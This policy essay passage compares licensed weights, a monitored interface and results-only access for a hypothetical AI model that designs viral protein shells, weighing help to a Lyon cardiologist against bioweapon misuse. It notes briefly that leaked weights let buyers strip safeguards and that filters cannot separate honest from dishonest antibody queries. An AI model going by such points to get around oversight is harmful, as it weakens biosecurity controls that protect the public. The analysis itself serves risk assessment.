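A hypothetical company has trained a model to design the protein shells of viruses. Doctors use harmless shells to carry genes into a patient's cells, and the model can predict which changes will let a shell reach a particular organ and evade the patient's antibodies. Someone could use the same predictions to help a dangerous virus infect more people or escape a vaccine. No public model is nearly as good. A cardiologist in Lyon wants a shell that reaches heart muscle and avoids the liver.

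Under an arrangement of **licensed copies**, she applies for the model as she would for MCNP, names her hospital and her purpose, and receives the weights within two weeks. She can try thousands of designs overnight, keep her patients' data in the building and retrain the model on each failed experiment. A thousand other laboratories can do the same. If one doctoral student sells a copy, the buyer can remove any safeguards, and neither the company nor any government can get it back. At the earlier assumed rate of one leak for every 10,000 copies, a thousand copies would carry about a 10 per cent risk of a leak.

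**A monitored interface for vetted users.** The researcher goes through the same checks but receives an account tied to her project on heart muscle. She gets answers in seconds. If she asks about the shell of an influenza virus, the system stops her and a reviewer calls. Questions about antibodies are harder to handle. She needs to ask one because many patients are immune to the viral shells that doctors now use, but a dishonest user could ask the identical question and apply the answer to another virus. No filter could tell the two users apart, though the company would at least have a record of who had asked. The company would also have to protect the only copy of the weights from foreign states, which no leading AI company can yet do.

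**Results only.** The researcher sends the company a description of what she needs. Its staff question the model, two virologists examine the designs, and three months later she receives three of them. Nobody outside the company can ask the model about antibodies. The designs may not work, and unlike with a proof, she can't tell by reading them. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent. Through the interface, she could have tested 50 in the same three months, raising that chance to over 99 per cent. Staff could still misuse the model, and anyone could read the designs once she published them.

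The interface looks like the best choice for this model as long as predicting antibodies is only one of many difficult steps towards a dangerous virus. Most of the remaining steps require a laboratory and skilled people, so the authorities would have time to act on a suspicious record. If tests showed that a few answers would get a small group most of the way to such a virus, the company should release only results, and the cardiologist would get only three designs. Licensed copies would make sense only after an equally capable model had become public, since there would then be little left to guard.
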